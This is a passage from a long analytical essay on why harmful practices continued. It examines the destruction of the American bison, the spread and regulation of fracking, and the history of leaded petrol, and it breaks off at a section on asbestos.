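The rise in exports could still have had another cause. Europeans might have wanted more leather in the 1870s, but then they would have imported more hides from everywhere, and the American share would have stayed about the same. Or American ranches and slaughterhouses might have been producing more cattle hides, which would have gone to other customers as well as Europe. To test these explanations, Taylor compared the American share of raw hide imports in Britain, France and Canada from 1866 to 1887. He used Canada as the control because he found no evidence that Canadian companies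 tanned bison hides.

In Britain and France, the American share was normally about 0.5%. During the southern slaughter, from 1872 to 1879, it was nearly five percentage points higher, roughly a tenfold increase. Canada had no such surge. During the northern slaughter, the share in Europe rose by only about one percentage point, which could have been chance.

Canada is a poor control, however, because it already got over 90% of its imported raw hides from the United States, and that share had little room to rise. Taylor found the same increase using only the British and French figures, so the increase does not depend on Canada. But the comparison with Canada is weaker evidence against other American causes than it seems. Direct evidence of the trade partly makes up for this weakness. Auctioneers in Liverpool sold 93,498 bison hides in 1873, and trade papers reported shipments to Le Havre and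 prices in Hamburg.

Taylor also uses trade figures to argue that railroads were less important than people think. Between 1876 and 1879, trains carried only 22.8% of the hides that reached New York, and boats carried the rest. But this figure covers every kind of hide, so it is weak evidence about bison. The dates are better evidence. In the south, the tracks predated the slaughter by several years, so they did not start it by themselves. In the north, the railroad reached Miles City, Montana, in December 1881, at the height of the killing. Taylor accepts that it may have been critical there, although steamboats already served the region.

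Without trains, hunters in Kansas would have found it much harder to sell hundreds of thousands of hides, but that doesn't mean the railroads triggered the slaughter. *Creative Destruction*, the notes to a chapter in a history of the western railroads, credits the historian Dobak with showing that railroads were not necessarily essential. Better rifles would also have sped up the slaughter, since in Taylor's model they have the same effect as more skill, but hunters still needed someone to buy the hides.

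### Drought, horses and Native hunters

Taylor's figures suggest that the export trade was not the only cause. Nine million bison over the 13 years from 1871 to 1883 is about 700,000 a year, and the herd in the worked example could survive that. The real kill was more concentrated, falling mainly on the southern herd in the 1870s. Even so, either the herds were smaller or slower to breed than in the example, or many bison were dying for other reasons. Hides that stayed in the United States may account for some of the difference. In 1878 an American trade journal reported that a large tannery in Cincinnati was working on bison hides and that few were still going to Europe.

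*The Destruction of the Bison*, by the historian Andrew Isenberg, describes pressures that began much earlier. Drought, cold and predators killed many bison. From the eighteenth century, horses competed with bison for grass and water, and made them easier to hunt. Settlers' cattle on the trails to Oregon, California and Santa Fe later damaged the river valleys where bison had grazed. Isenberg considers *Bison Ecology and Bison Diplomacy* (1991), by the historian Dan Flores, one of the best studies of these environmental causes.

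Native hunters also contributed to the decline. By 1850, traders were sending 200,000 to 300,000 robes a year down the Missouri River. Hunting from horseback was an eighteenth-century innovation, and the hunters sometimes wasted much of what they killed. Isenberg rejects the popular idea that Plains peoples killed only what they needed and used every part of the animal. He writes that without human hunters the bison would not have come close to extinction, and he does not think drought or disease was the main cause.

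Taylor replies that if the herds had been larger in 1870, the hide hunters would probably just have taken longer to destroy them. That is likely if hunters kept coming as long as hunting was profitable. But smaller herds left less time for anyone to save them, and historians disagree about how small the herds were. *Creative Destruction* prefers an estimate of six million, based on Flores, to Isenberg's 15 million.

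The bison in Canada disappeared without the new tanning method. Beginning in the 1820s, the Métis, people of mixed Native and European descent, organized large yearly hunts from settlements near what is now Winnipeg. They and other Native hunters supplied the Hudson's Bay Company with pemmican, a mixture of dried meat, fat and fruit that fed its fur traders and boat crews. By the 1860s the company needed more than 100 tons of it a year. Hunting for pemmican, robes and the hunters' own food may have killed over 300,000 bison a year. The relatively small Canadian herd was gone by 1879, before American hide hunters moved north.

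*Provisioning the HBC* (2012) adds that the company, which had a monopoly, paid Native hunters less and less after 1821. As the only buyer, with its own interest in a lasting food supply, the company had a reason to protect the herds, but it did not control the hunters' access to them. The Canadian case suggests that Taylor's three conditions explain the speed of the American slaughter better than they explain why bison disappeared. An older trade could also destroy a herd under open access over several decades.

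### The army and the treaties

Some historians hold the US government responsible. David Smits argued in 1994 that the army had a policy of wiping out the bison to defeat the Plains nations, and that commanders passed it on in secret orders. He collected many accounts of soldiers killing bison for no practical purpose. Taylor objects that nobody has found the orders and that the accounts describe soldiers killing tens or hundreds of animals at a time, not hundreds of thousands.

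The evidence that officials welcomed the slaughter is much stronger. Columbus Delano, the secretary of the interior, wrote in his report for 1873 that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo." He expected that without bison, Native people would have to depend on farming. He also refused to keep hide hunters out of Sioux land. Generals Sherman and Sheridan expressed similar views in speeches.

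The United States had promised several nations that lived on the bison the exclusive right to hunt them on their remaining land. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2024) describes the treaties, which were signed in the late 1860s with nations including the Comanche, Cheyenne and Lakota. The nations gave up large areas of land partly in return for this right, and many of the treaties barred settlers from hunting the animals. Before the treaties, some of the nations also had their own rules about who owned which hunting grounds, as Ostrom's villagers had rules for their pasture.

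So the herds were open to everyone because the government did not enforce the limits it had signed. Taylor treats open access as a background condition, but it was partly a choice by people in Washington.

The army's campaigns may also have done more harm to the bison than the soldiers' own hunting, because they opened the northern plains to hide hunters. Hide hunters mostly stayed out of the region in the 1870s because the Sioux made it too dangerous. After the Sioux defeated Custer in 1876, the army fought them relentlessly, and their leader Sitting Bull surrendered in 1881. The hunters arrived in force at about the same time, and by 1883 they were running out of bison.

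### The warnings

In the 1860s people disagreed about how soon the bison would disappear. In 1866 a writer in *Harper's Magazine* discussed a bill to restrict the hunt and called the animals' extermination "now impending." But most observers expected the herds to shrink slowly over several decades, as they had further east, according to the historian Robert Utley, whom Taylor quotes in a 2007 version of *Buffalo Hunt*. Native leaders who signed treaties in those years did not expect the herds to vanish so quickly either.

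People saw the danger soon after the tanning method changed. On 17 August 1872, *The Times* of London reported that English tanners had succeeded in softening bison hides where New York tanners had failed, and that hunters were eagerly supplying them. It warned that if this continued, it would take "but a few years to wipe the herds out of existence." It said falling prices might end the trade first, but prices held. In 1876 the Harvard naturalist Joel Allen wrote that no other large American animal was more certain to die out. Many other Americans wrote to newspapers and congressmen to complain that the slaughter was wasteful and wrong.

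In June 1874 Congress passed a bill that would have allowed only Native hunters to kill female bison on federal land. President Grant did not sign it, and because Congress had adjourned, the bill died without a formal veto (a "pocket veto").

By the time of the bill, most of the bison in Kansas were already dead, but exports had not yet peaked. The bill might have saved many animals further south if the government had enforced it, but enforcement would have been difficult. The *Harper's* writer had already pointed out that the hunters were too far from any authority to fear a law without officers to back it up.

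Taylor suggests that Congress could have taxed exports instead. Nearly all the hides left through a few ports, where inspectors could have told bison from cattle. Because the world price was fixed, American hunters would have borne the whole tax. In his model, a tax that halved what a hunter received would double the size of the herd at which hunting stopped paying. The government could also limit a hunt when it wanted to. It capped the yearly kill of seals on Alaska's Pribilof Islands at 100,000, but a few islands with one company in charge were much easier to police than the Plains.

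Taylor is unsure whether the government failed to act on purpose or through ignorance. The government was also dealing with a financial panic, wars on the Plains and the rebuilding of the South, and it had very poor information about how many bison were being killed. In 2007 he traced the ultimate cause of the slaughter to Europe, but by 2011 he blamed both European demand and American policy failure. The later view fits the evidence better, because if the government had limited the kill, Americans could have sold hides to Europe for much longer.

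### The nations that lived on bison

The harm fell mainly on people who had no say in the trade. By the early 1880s, the Plains nations had almost no game and too little food from the government, and some people ate horses, mules and old clothing to survive. Others gathered bison bones and sold them for fertilizer. In *Our Indian Wards* (1880), George Manypenny, a former US commissioner of Indian affairs, complained that the killing had taken away the support on which the Plains peoples had always relied. People in government could therefore have known about the harm while it was happening.

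Feir and colleagues measured the effects of the slaughter by comparing Native American nations that had relied on bison with nations that never had. Their earliest evidence is height, which depends partly on how well people eat as children. Between 1888 and 1903, the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team measured about 15,000 Native Americans. Among those born before 1870, people from the bison nations were about 2.7 cm taller than the others and were among the tallest people in the world. Among those born after the bison were gone, this advantage had almost disappeared.

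Boas's team could not measure children who had already died, so these figures may understate the damage. According to the 1900 census, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations than in the others. Working-age men were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation. From 1945 to 2019, average income per person was about 25% lower (roughly $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars).

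The height data are the best evidence that the slaughter caused the harm, because they cover the same nations before and after it. The census and income figures come only from afterwards, and the bison nations already differed from the others before the slaughter. For example, they were more likely to be nomadic. The income gap remained after Feir and colleagues controlled for such differences and for wars, railways, farmland quality and later federal policy.

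Hunters who lost the bison had few other ways to earn a living. They generally needed an official's permission to leave their reservations, and the government encouraged them to farm, often on dry land and with little experience. Ranching would have suited many of them better, but officials resisted it and few could borrow money to buy cattle. Feir and colleagues found that bison nations with easier access to credit in 1870 later caught up more. The loss might have done less lasting damage if the government had let people move and helped them start again.

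### The herds that survived

In 1886 Hornaday persuaded the Smithsonian to send him west to shoot bison for a museum display while some were still left. He needed two expeditions, four months and the help of professional hunters to find enough. He later became a leading campaigner to save the species.

By then a few ranchers had begun to breed captured bison. The Texas rancher Charles Goodnight owned one of the five herds from which almost all American bison now descend. Taylor thinks these private herds probably saved the species until federal law began to protect it in the mid-1890s. In the early twentieth century, the American Bison Society, with Hornaday as its first president, helped to establish bison in fenced reserves. Isenberg notes that living in these reserves made the bison partly domesticated, so people saved the species without restoring the wild herds.

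Taylor takes the ranchers' success as proof that the slaughter required open access, since owned bison survived. But ranchers could protect only a small number. Another economist, Dean Lueck, argued that owning whole herds would have cost too much, because bison are hard to handle and need enormous fenced areas. Private ownership could keep the species alive, but only a limit on hunting could have kept millions of bison on the Plains. The law of the 1890s was a forced limit, because it came after the damage.

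### Who could have stopped it

The coordination reading fits the hide hunters well. A hunter who went home in 1873 would have lost a good income, and another crew would have shot the animals he spared. Many hunters probably didn't care what happened to the herds, but the result would have been much the same if they had. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted a rule that bound everyone, because the government never imposed one.

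The explanation based on motives fits the officials better. Delano knew what the hunters were doing, had the authority to keep them out of Sioux land, and thought the country would benefit if the bison disappeared. His report is written evidence for this explanation. Grant's reasons are less clear. He may have shared Delano's view or doubted that anyone could enforce the bill.

Lack of foresight explains little of what happened after 1872. It explains more about the 1860s, when both sides signed treaties without expecting hunters to destroy the herds within 15 years. But if the government had honored those treaties, they would have protected many bison, whether or not anyone foresaw a new way to tan hides.

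The destruction of the bison therefore supports a narrower claim than that humanity can't be trusted. The Plains nations had secured hunting rights by treaty, and a majority in Congress voted for at least a partial limit on hunting. The people who could have enforced a limit had little to lose from the slaughter, and some of them wanted it to continue. Better rules might have saved the herds, as people who stress institutions would expect, but the government already had some of those rules and chose not to enforce them.

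## How fracking spread and what limited it

The oil and gas under American land have owners, unlike the bison, which hide hunters could kill freely. A drilling company must first lease the rights from the landowner, or from whoever has bought them, so the main problem with fracking is externalities rather than open access. Most of its harms fall on neighbours who may get no share of the money. Its benefits also reach far more people than the hide trade's did, because most households use gas or electricity.

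### How a fracked well works

Shale holds oil and gas in pores so small and poorly connected that very little flows into an ordinary well. A crew drills straight down, often for two or three kilometres. It then curves the well until it runs sideways through the shale, as Thomasnet's *Fracking Drives Oil, Natural Gas Growth* describes. The sideways section may run for another two or three kilometres. The crew lines the hole with steel pipe and cement to keep gas and fluids out of the groundwater above.

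Small explosive charges then punch holes in the far end of the pipe. Pumps force in water, sand and chemicals until the rock cracks, and the sand holds the cracks open when the pumps stop. The crew seals off that section and repeats the process, sometimes dozens of times, working back towards the vertical part of the well. Oil and gas flow out through the cracks, along with some of the injected water and often a much larger amount of salty water that was already in the rock. The company has to reuse this wastewater, treat it, or pump it down another deep well.

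People use the word "fracking" both for cracking the rock and for the whole operation, which confuses arguments about its harms. A company can truthfully say that the cracks almost never reach drinking water, even when a surface spill or poor cement in the well has contaminated its neighbours' water.

### The American boom

Engineers first tried fracking in Kansas in 1947, and American companies had used it for more than six decades by the time of the boom, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Hydraulic fracturing accounts for about half of current U.S. crude oil production* (2016). In the late 1990s the Texas company Mitchell Energy found a cheap, mostly water-based fluid that worked in shale. After 2002 companies combined this fluid with horizontal drilling, which lets one well reach far more of the rock.

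Enerdata, an energy research company, reports EIA's figures for gas:

| | 2000 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Fracked wells | about 26,000 | about 300,000 |
| Gas from them, billion cubic feet a day | 3.6 | more than 53 |
| Share of US gas production | under 7% | 67% |

Output from fracked wells grew about fifteenfold in 15 years. Horizontal fracked wells became the main way of developing new oil and gas in October 2011, Daily Energy Insider reports, and made up 69% of new wells in 2016. Because each of these wells produces so much, national output kept rising even as the number of working wells fell from 1,035,000 in 2014 to 982,000 in 2018, according to EIA (2020).

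### What regulators knew about drinking water

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate the injection of fluids underground. For two decades the agency did not apply the law to fracking. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that fracking a coal seam in Alabama counted as injection, and the EPA began to study the risk.

In 2004 the EPA concluded that fracking coal seams posed little or no threat to drinking water and needed no further study. Its staff had reviewed earlier publications and interviewed officials, but they had not tested water before and after fracking. Weston Wilson, an engineer at the agency, wrote to Congress that the conclusion was scientifically unsound and that most of the expert reviewers appeared to have conflicts of interest. The assessment was also about coal seams, whereas the later boom was mainly in shale, where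 each well needs much more water.

In 2005 Congress exempted fracking from the federal injection rules unless the fluid contained diesel. Critics call this the "Halliburton loophole," after an oil services company that Vice President Dick Cheney had once run. States still issued drilling permits and set standards for wells, and federal rules still covered wastewater disposal wells, but the exemption removed a national check just before the industry's fastest growth. Democrats in Congress reported in 2011 that companies had since injected more than 32 million gallons of fluid containing diesel, apparently without the permits that the law still required.

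According to EPA's *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), Congress asked for a broader study in 2009, after the public began to raise concerns. The agency published a draft in June 2015, when fracked wells already supplied most American gas. APM Reports (2016) found that senior officials changed the press release at the last minute to stress that the scientists had found no "widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water. The EPA's panel of outside science advisers objected that the agency had not supported this conclusion with numbers, though four of the panel's 30 members disagreed.

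The final version, in December 2016, left the phrase out and stated that fracking can affect drinking water in some circumstances, including spills, faulty wells, poorly treated wastewater, and taking water where it is scarce. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, called the change an "abandonment of science," according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA releases final report on fracing, drinking water* (2016).

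Both versions could be true. Companies were fracking about 25,000 to 30,000 wells a year, according to figures in *API Support for No Widespread Effects Finding* (2020). If one in 100 had contaminated a neighbour's water, there would have been 250 to 300 cases a year, too few to show up in national statistics but serious for the families involved. The EPA could not estimate the real rate. Its science adviser, Thomas Burke, said little data existed on water quality "before, during, or prior to" fracking, The Washington Times (2016) reported.

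Much of this ignorance was avoidable. Testing a household's water before drilling costs little compared with a well, and it doesn't require predicting harms, which the Collingridge dilemma says is hard to do early in a technology's development. Companies also withheld information. An EPA analysis of the industry's registry found that they kept at least one chemical secret in more than 70% of disclosures.

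### Babies born near the wells

The best-known study of fracking and health is *Hydraulic Fracturing and Infant Health* (2017), by the economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Katherine Meckel. They used the birth records of 1,125,748 babies born in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2013, according to the research review *The human health effects of unconventional oil and gas development (UOGD)*. Because people who live near wells may differ from people who don't, they tested whether the gap in health between babies born close to a well site and those born further away changed once fracking began there. They also compared siblings.

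Currie and colleagues found that fracking raised the chance of a low-weight baby (under 2.5 kilograms) by about 25% for mothers living within a kilometre of a well. The effect was much smaller between one and three kilometres, and they found little sign of any beyond that. If 65 in every 1,000 babies would otherwise have been low-weight, a 25% increase adds about 16. They estimated that about 29,000 American babies a year were born within a kilometre of a fracked well, so the same increase would mean roughly 470 extra low-weight births a year. Low birth weight makes later health problems more likely.

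The study doesn't identify the cause, which could be polluted air or water, noise, or stress. *Drinking Water, Fracking, and Infant Health*, by Elaine Hill and Lala Ma, gives some evidence for water. They counted the wells drilled during each pregnancy near the source of the community's water supply. Among 325,439 births, more drilling was associated with lower birth weights and more premature babies.

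Other results are less consistent. Many researchers score each home by dividing one by its distance from each well and adding the results. For example, a home one kilometre from one well and four from another scores 1 + ¼, or 1.25. Using similar scores, Casey and colleagues found more premature births in Pennsylvania but no effect on the weight of babies born at full term. In Colorado, McKenzie and colleagues found more congenital heart defects among babies with more wells nearby, but also higher birth weights, as *Perinatal Outcomes and Unconventional Natural Gas Operations in Southwest Pennsylvania* points out. The scores treat every well as equally polluting and ignore the wind, so they probably mismeasure many babies' exposure.

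Early research on adults was weaker still. In a 2012 survey of 492 Pennsylvanians, those living within a kilometre of a gas well reported an average of 3.27 symptoms, compared with 1.60 among those more than two kilometres away, according to *Critical evaluation of human health risks due to hydraulic fracturing*. But people worried about a well may notice or report more symptoms. In 2023, University of Pittsburgh researchers found that children living within a mile of a well were about five to seven times as likely to develop lymphoma as children with no well within five miles, but found no such link for leukaemia. The lymphoma estimate depends on few cases because the disease is rare in children, but it is too large to dismiss.

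Currie's study is the most convincing because it is large and compares the same places before and after drilling. Nobody could have done it before the boom, because it needed thousands of births near working wells. The harm to babies is therefore the best evidence in this case for the foresight reading.

### Earthquakes in Oklahoma

Before 2009, Oklahoma usually had one or two earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more, about the size people notice. In 2015 it had about 900. A magnitude 5.7 earthquake near the town of Prague destroyed or damaged homes in 2011, and a magnitude 5.8 earthquake hit Pawnee in September 2016.

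Most of the earthquakes came from disposing of wastewater, and few from fracking itself. Oil companies in northern and central Oklahoma were drilling into layers that yielded many barrels of ancient salt water for each barrel of oil. They pumped the water into a deeper formation, the Arbuckle, which lies close to old faults in the rock below. According to the US Geological Survey, used fracking fluid made up only a small part of what they injected. But many of the oil wells were horizontal and fracked, so the drilling boom still produced the water.

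Friction keeps a fault from slipping, and water pressure reduces the friction. In a simple model, a fault slips when

τ > μ(σ − p)

where τ is the stress pushing the two sides past each other, μ is the friction coefficient, σ is the stress clamping them together, and p is the pressure of the water in the rock. Suppose that μ is 0.6, σ is 100 megapascals and p is 40. The fault can then resist a stress of 36. If injection raises p to 42, it can resist only 34.8, and a fault that was already carrying a stress of 35 will slip.

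Geologists had known for about 40 years that injecting fluid underground could cause earthquakes. In the 1960s the US Army injected chemical waste beneath an arsenal near Denver, and the geologist David Evans showed that local earthquakes rose and fell with the amount injected. Government scientists later turned small earthquakes on and off at Rangely, Colorado, by raising and lowering the pressure in an oil field. Yet the federal rules for disposal wells aimed to protect drinking water, not to prevent earthquakes. In 2013 Oklahoma's geological survey still described the Prague earthquake as consistent with natural causes. It did not publicly blame wastewater for most of the state's earthquakes until April 2015.

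Early in 2016 the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, which regulates the industry, told the operators of more than 600 disposal wells to cut their injection to about 40% below the 2014 level. The number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more fell to about 600 in 2016, 300 in 2017 and fewer than 100 in 2019. The rules weren't the only cause, because the price of oil had collapsed and companies were already producing less water. Even so, the fall is strong evidence that injection caused the earthquakes. The Pawnee earthquake came after the cuts, because pressure takes months or years to spread and fade. The largest Denver earthquakes had also come after the army stopped injecting.

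Texas then had the same problem. Companies injected more and more wastewater in the west of the state, and regulators began to restrict them in 2021, after earthquakes had become common there. A magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck in November 2022. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this, since neighboring Oklahoma had already had the same problem.

### Leaking methane

Natural gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while it stays in the air. In 2011 Robert Howarth and two colleagues at Cornell University argued that between 3.6% and 7.9% of the gas from a shale well escaped, enough to make shale gas worse for the climate than coal. Other scientists, including some at Cornell, thought this estimate was much too high, and almost nobody had measured the leaks on a large scale.

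*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) combined measurements from across the industry and estimated that about 2.3% of American gas leaked in 2015, some 60% more than the EPA's official figure. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) surveyed six regions from aircraft and found leaks ranging from 0.75% to 9.63% of production, with an average of about 3%. Both estimates cover all oil and gas wells, fracked or not.

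Whether gas is better than coal depends on the leak rate and on how far ahead one looks. Burning a kilogram of methane produces 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If a fraction L of the gas leaks, the total effect for each kilogram burned is

2.75 + G × L/(1 − L)

where G is the warming from a kilogram of methane compared with a kilogram of carbon dioxide. G is about 83 over 20 years and 30 over a century. A typical coal plant emits about 2.5 times as much carbon dioxide as an efficient gas plant for the same electricity, which gives the following rough comparison.

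| Gas that leaks | Warming compared with coal, over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 1% | 52% | 44% |
| 2.3% | 68% | 50% |
| 3% | 77% | 53% |
| 5% | 104% | 63% |

At the average measured leak rate, gas is better for the climate than coal over both periods, so Howarth's conclusion was probably wrong for electricity. But Howarth was right to warn that official figures were too low, and gas from the leakiest fields may be worse than coal for decades. The table also leaves out methane from coal mines, which makes coal look better than it is.

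Leaks should be relatively easy to reduce, since Sherwin and colleagues found that under 2% of well sites caused at least half of all well-site emissions. Companies could sell the gas they save, but finding and repairing leaks can cost more than the gas is worth. Congress approved a fee on excess methane in 2022, but a new majority blocked the rule for collecting it in early 2025 and later postponed the fee until 2034.

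### What people gained

Catherine Hausman and Ryan Kellogg estimated in *Welfare and Distributional Implications of Shale Gas* (2015) that the shale gas boom had cut the price of gas by $3.45 per thousand cubic feet by 2013, to about half what it would otherwise have been. Gas users gained and many existing producers lost. They put the net gain at about $48 billion a year, before subtracting environmental damage.

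Cheap gas also displaced coal. Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2007 to 16% in 2023, while gas's share roughly doubled to 43%. John Coglianese and two colleagues attributed 92% of the fall in coal production between 2008 and 2016 to the lower price of gas relative to coal, and 6% to environmental rules. In *The downstream air pollution impacts of the transition from coal to natural gas in the United States* (2020), Jennifer Burney compared places before and after nearby coal units closed. She estimated that the closures saved about 26,600 lives between 2005 and 2016, with a range of 2,700 to almost 50,000.

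People near the wells gained too, on average. James Feyrer and colleagues found that each million dollars of new oil and gas production brought a county about $80,000 in wages and $132,000 in royalties and business income. In *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing* (2019), Alexander Bartik, with Currie, Greenstone and Christopher Knittel, used changes in incomes, house prices and population to estimate what fracking was worth to local people after accounting for its nuisances. They estimated about $2,500 per household a year, although the figure was close to zero in some regions.

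This estimate relies on people knowing the risks when they decide where to live and what to pay for a house, but much of the health research appeared after the years the estimate covers. The average also combines landowners who receive royalties with tenants who get the truck traffic and noise but no royalties. A study of Pennsylvania house prices found that, among homes near a gas well, those with piped water gained slightly in value, while those that relied on groundwater lost a lot.

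### What stopped or limited fracking

New York has some of the same gas-bearing shale as Pennsylvania. In 2008 its government began to review high-volume fracking, and it issued no permits in the meantime. In December 2014 Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban, after the state's health commissioner concluded that the risks were too uncertain. The legislature made the ban permanent in 2020. New York officials could study drilling in Pennsylvania, so they had better evidence than Pennsylvania's officials had when drilling began there. A commission of four states and the federal government banned fracking in the Delaware River basin in 2021. In July 2026 opponents of that ban expected a committee of the House of Representatives to vote on an amendment overturning the commission's power to ban fracking, but Marcellus Drilling News complained in *Republicans Caved, Didn't Offer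 Amendment Overturning DRBC Frack Ban* (2026) that nobody proposed it.

New York's restraint lowered property values by about 23% in the parts of the state that stood to gain most from drilling, according to a 2016 study by Andrew Boslett and two colleagues. The state also kept burning gas from Pennsylvania, which bore the local harms of fracking that New York avoided.

England stopped fracking later than New York, after some wells had been fracked but before the industry had grown. DrillOrDrop (2022) reports that companies have used high-volume fracking on only three onshore wells in the United Kingdom, all near Blackpool, and that residents felt earthquakes from all three. The government paused the work after the first earthquakes in 2011 and later allowed it to resume under strict limits. In August 2019 Cuadrilla set off a magnitude 2.9 earthquake (the Pawnee earthquake released more than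 20,000 times as much energy). Two months later ministers imposed a moratorium. The UK government's *Government ends support for fracking* explains that they did so because the industry regulator had concluded that nobody could accurately predict the tremors.

The moratorium is a presumption against giving consent, and the minister must still consider each application on its merits (statement in Harris, 2022). It has never been a full legal ban. Liz Truss lifted it as prime minister in September 2022, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored it on his second day in office (DrillOrDrop, 2022). The government introduced an Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026), and the House of Commons began its second-reading debate in December. Holder (2026) writes that the bill aims to block fracking permanently, but ministers have described a narrower measure that would end new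 licences usable for shale fracking in England (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Existing licences would stay under the moratorium (DrillOrDrop, 2025).

The moratorium also applies only above certain volumes, as Hayhurst (2026) explains in *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*. It covers operations that inject more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total, so nine stages of 900 cubic metres would be exempt. Companies want to use smaller volumes at three English sites. The energy minister Martin McCluskey told Parliament in September 2026 that there was no clear evidence that such work causes earthquakes people can feel, while the local MP Alison Hume said there was strong evidence of similar risks.

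Ownership may help explain why England and Pennsylvania chose differently. In Britain the state owns the oil and gas, so people living near a site could expect the noise and tremors but not the royalties an American landowner could get. English ministers also gave up less, because nobody had yet produced shale gas there commercially and it was unclear whether anyone could do so at a profit.

| Place | What limited fracking | Before or after harm there? |
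|---|---|---|
| New York | A review from 2008, then a ban | Before |
| England | A moratorium, since 2019 with one short break | After small earthquakes, but before the industry spread |
| Oklahoma | Limits on wastewater injection | After hundreds of earthquakes |
| United States as a whole | Low oil and gas prices | After, and only for a time |

Low prices slowed drilling regardless of how much harm it did. Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and the number of American rigs drilling for oil dropped from about 1,600 to just over 300. When prices recovered and wells became more productive, output rose to new records. Drillers had partly caused the fall in prices, since each company gained by pumping more even though together they were oversupplying the market.

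### Ignorance, delay and trade-offs

The description "deployed before the risks were understood" fits fracking best on health and drinking water. Companies had drilled tens of thousands of wells before anyone knew whether they harmed babies nearby, and Congress relaxed federal oversight in 2005 on thin evidence. The description fits earthquakes less well, because geologists understood the danger before the boom and regulators acted late. Once regulators acted, oil companies kept operating under rules that applied to all of them, as one would expect on the coordination reading. Scientists sincerely disagreed about methane, and measurements have largely settled the dispute, but politicians have not acted consistently on the results.

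National production has continued since researchers published the evidence of harm. That could be callousness, or a reasonable judgment that cheaper energy and fewer deaths from coal smoke are worth the harm. If Congress had stopped fracking in 2005 to wait for better studies, coal plants would probably have stayed open longer, and on Burney's central estimate thousands more people would have died. These benefits don't excuse the harms that were cheap to avoid. Legislators could have required companies to test water before drilling, keep wells further from homes and monitor for earthquakes, and the country would still have had most of the gas.

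The history of fracking counts against the second premise of the distrust argument, that people go on until a forced limit stops them. New York and England both gave up fracking before it had spread there, though elected governments elsewhere with similar information let it continue. Neither had to do without gas, because New York could buy it from Pennsylvania and Britain has bought large amounts of liquefied gas from the United States.

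## What was known about leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs

Hardly anyone now defends leaded petrol, asbestos or CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans), which are standard examples of technologies that spread before people understood them. Whether they deserve this reputation depends on when companies began to sell each product, when somebody first gave a credible warning, when scientists had strong evidence, and when governments set a limit.

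### Leaded petrol

Car makers in the 1920s wanted more powerful engines, but petrol tended to "knock," meaning that some of it exploded too early in the cylinder. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a tiny amount of tetraethyl lead prevented this. Alcohol worked too, but engines needed far more of it and General Motors could not patent it.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts might be a serious threat to public health. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted that nobody had done any experiments. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded petrol in February 1923.

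The first people to die were workers who handled the concentrated lead additive. About 15 died in 1924, some in straitjackets, according to slides from the British research centre CCCEP (2015). New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. But the deaths did not show whether exhaust would harm the public, who would breathe in much less lead. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would come on so slowly that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awaken to the situation."

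In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a one-day conference in Washington on leaded petrol, and the companies suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. In January 1926 it reported that it had found no good grounds for recommending a ban. It also warned that longer use might reveal damage that develops more slowly, and asked the government to keep studying the question. The government did not pay for those studies. Sales resumed, and New York City lifted its ban in 1928.

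For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati whose laboratory relied on money from the lead additive's makers. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in everyone's body and does no harm below a certain level. As evidence, he cited the lead he had found in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so their lead levels could not show how much lead was natural.

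In the 1950s Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air was contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as they would naturally. Kehoe had shown that this lead was common, but not that it was natural or safe.

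Evidence of harm to ordinary children took longer to emerge. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues compared children by the amount of lead in their baby teeth. After allowing for differences between families, they found that children with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least.

Governments had already begun to act. West Germany limited lead in petrol from 1972, and the EPA announced a gradual reduction in the United States in 1973. One reason was that lead ruined catalytic converters, which car makers needed to meet new pollution rules. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol fell by about half, and the average amount in Americans' blood fell by 37%. These parallel falls made it hard to maintain that exhaust contributed little to the lead in people's blood. Even so, Algeria, the last country to sell leaded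 petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

In 2022, Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 points each on average. For people born between 1966 and 1970, the estimated average loss was about 5.9 points. They used blood samples from 1976 onwards, estimated earlier exposure from how much leaded petrol Americans had bought, and converted the results into IQ points. The totals are rough because some of the lead came from paint and pipes, and the figures for people born before the 1970s depend on these exposure estimates.

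For about half a century, some scientists suspected that leaded petrol was harmful and others disputed it. The dispute was partly sincere, because the effect on any one child was too small for a doctor to notice. But General Motors and its partners had a financial interest in the answer and paid for most of the research, which supports the explanation based on motives.

### Asbestos

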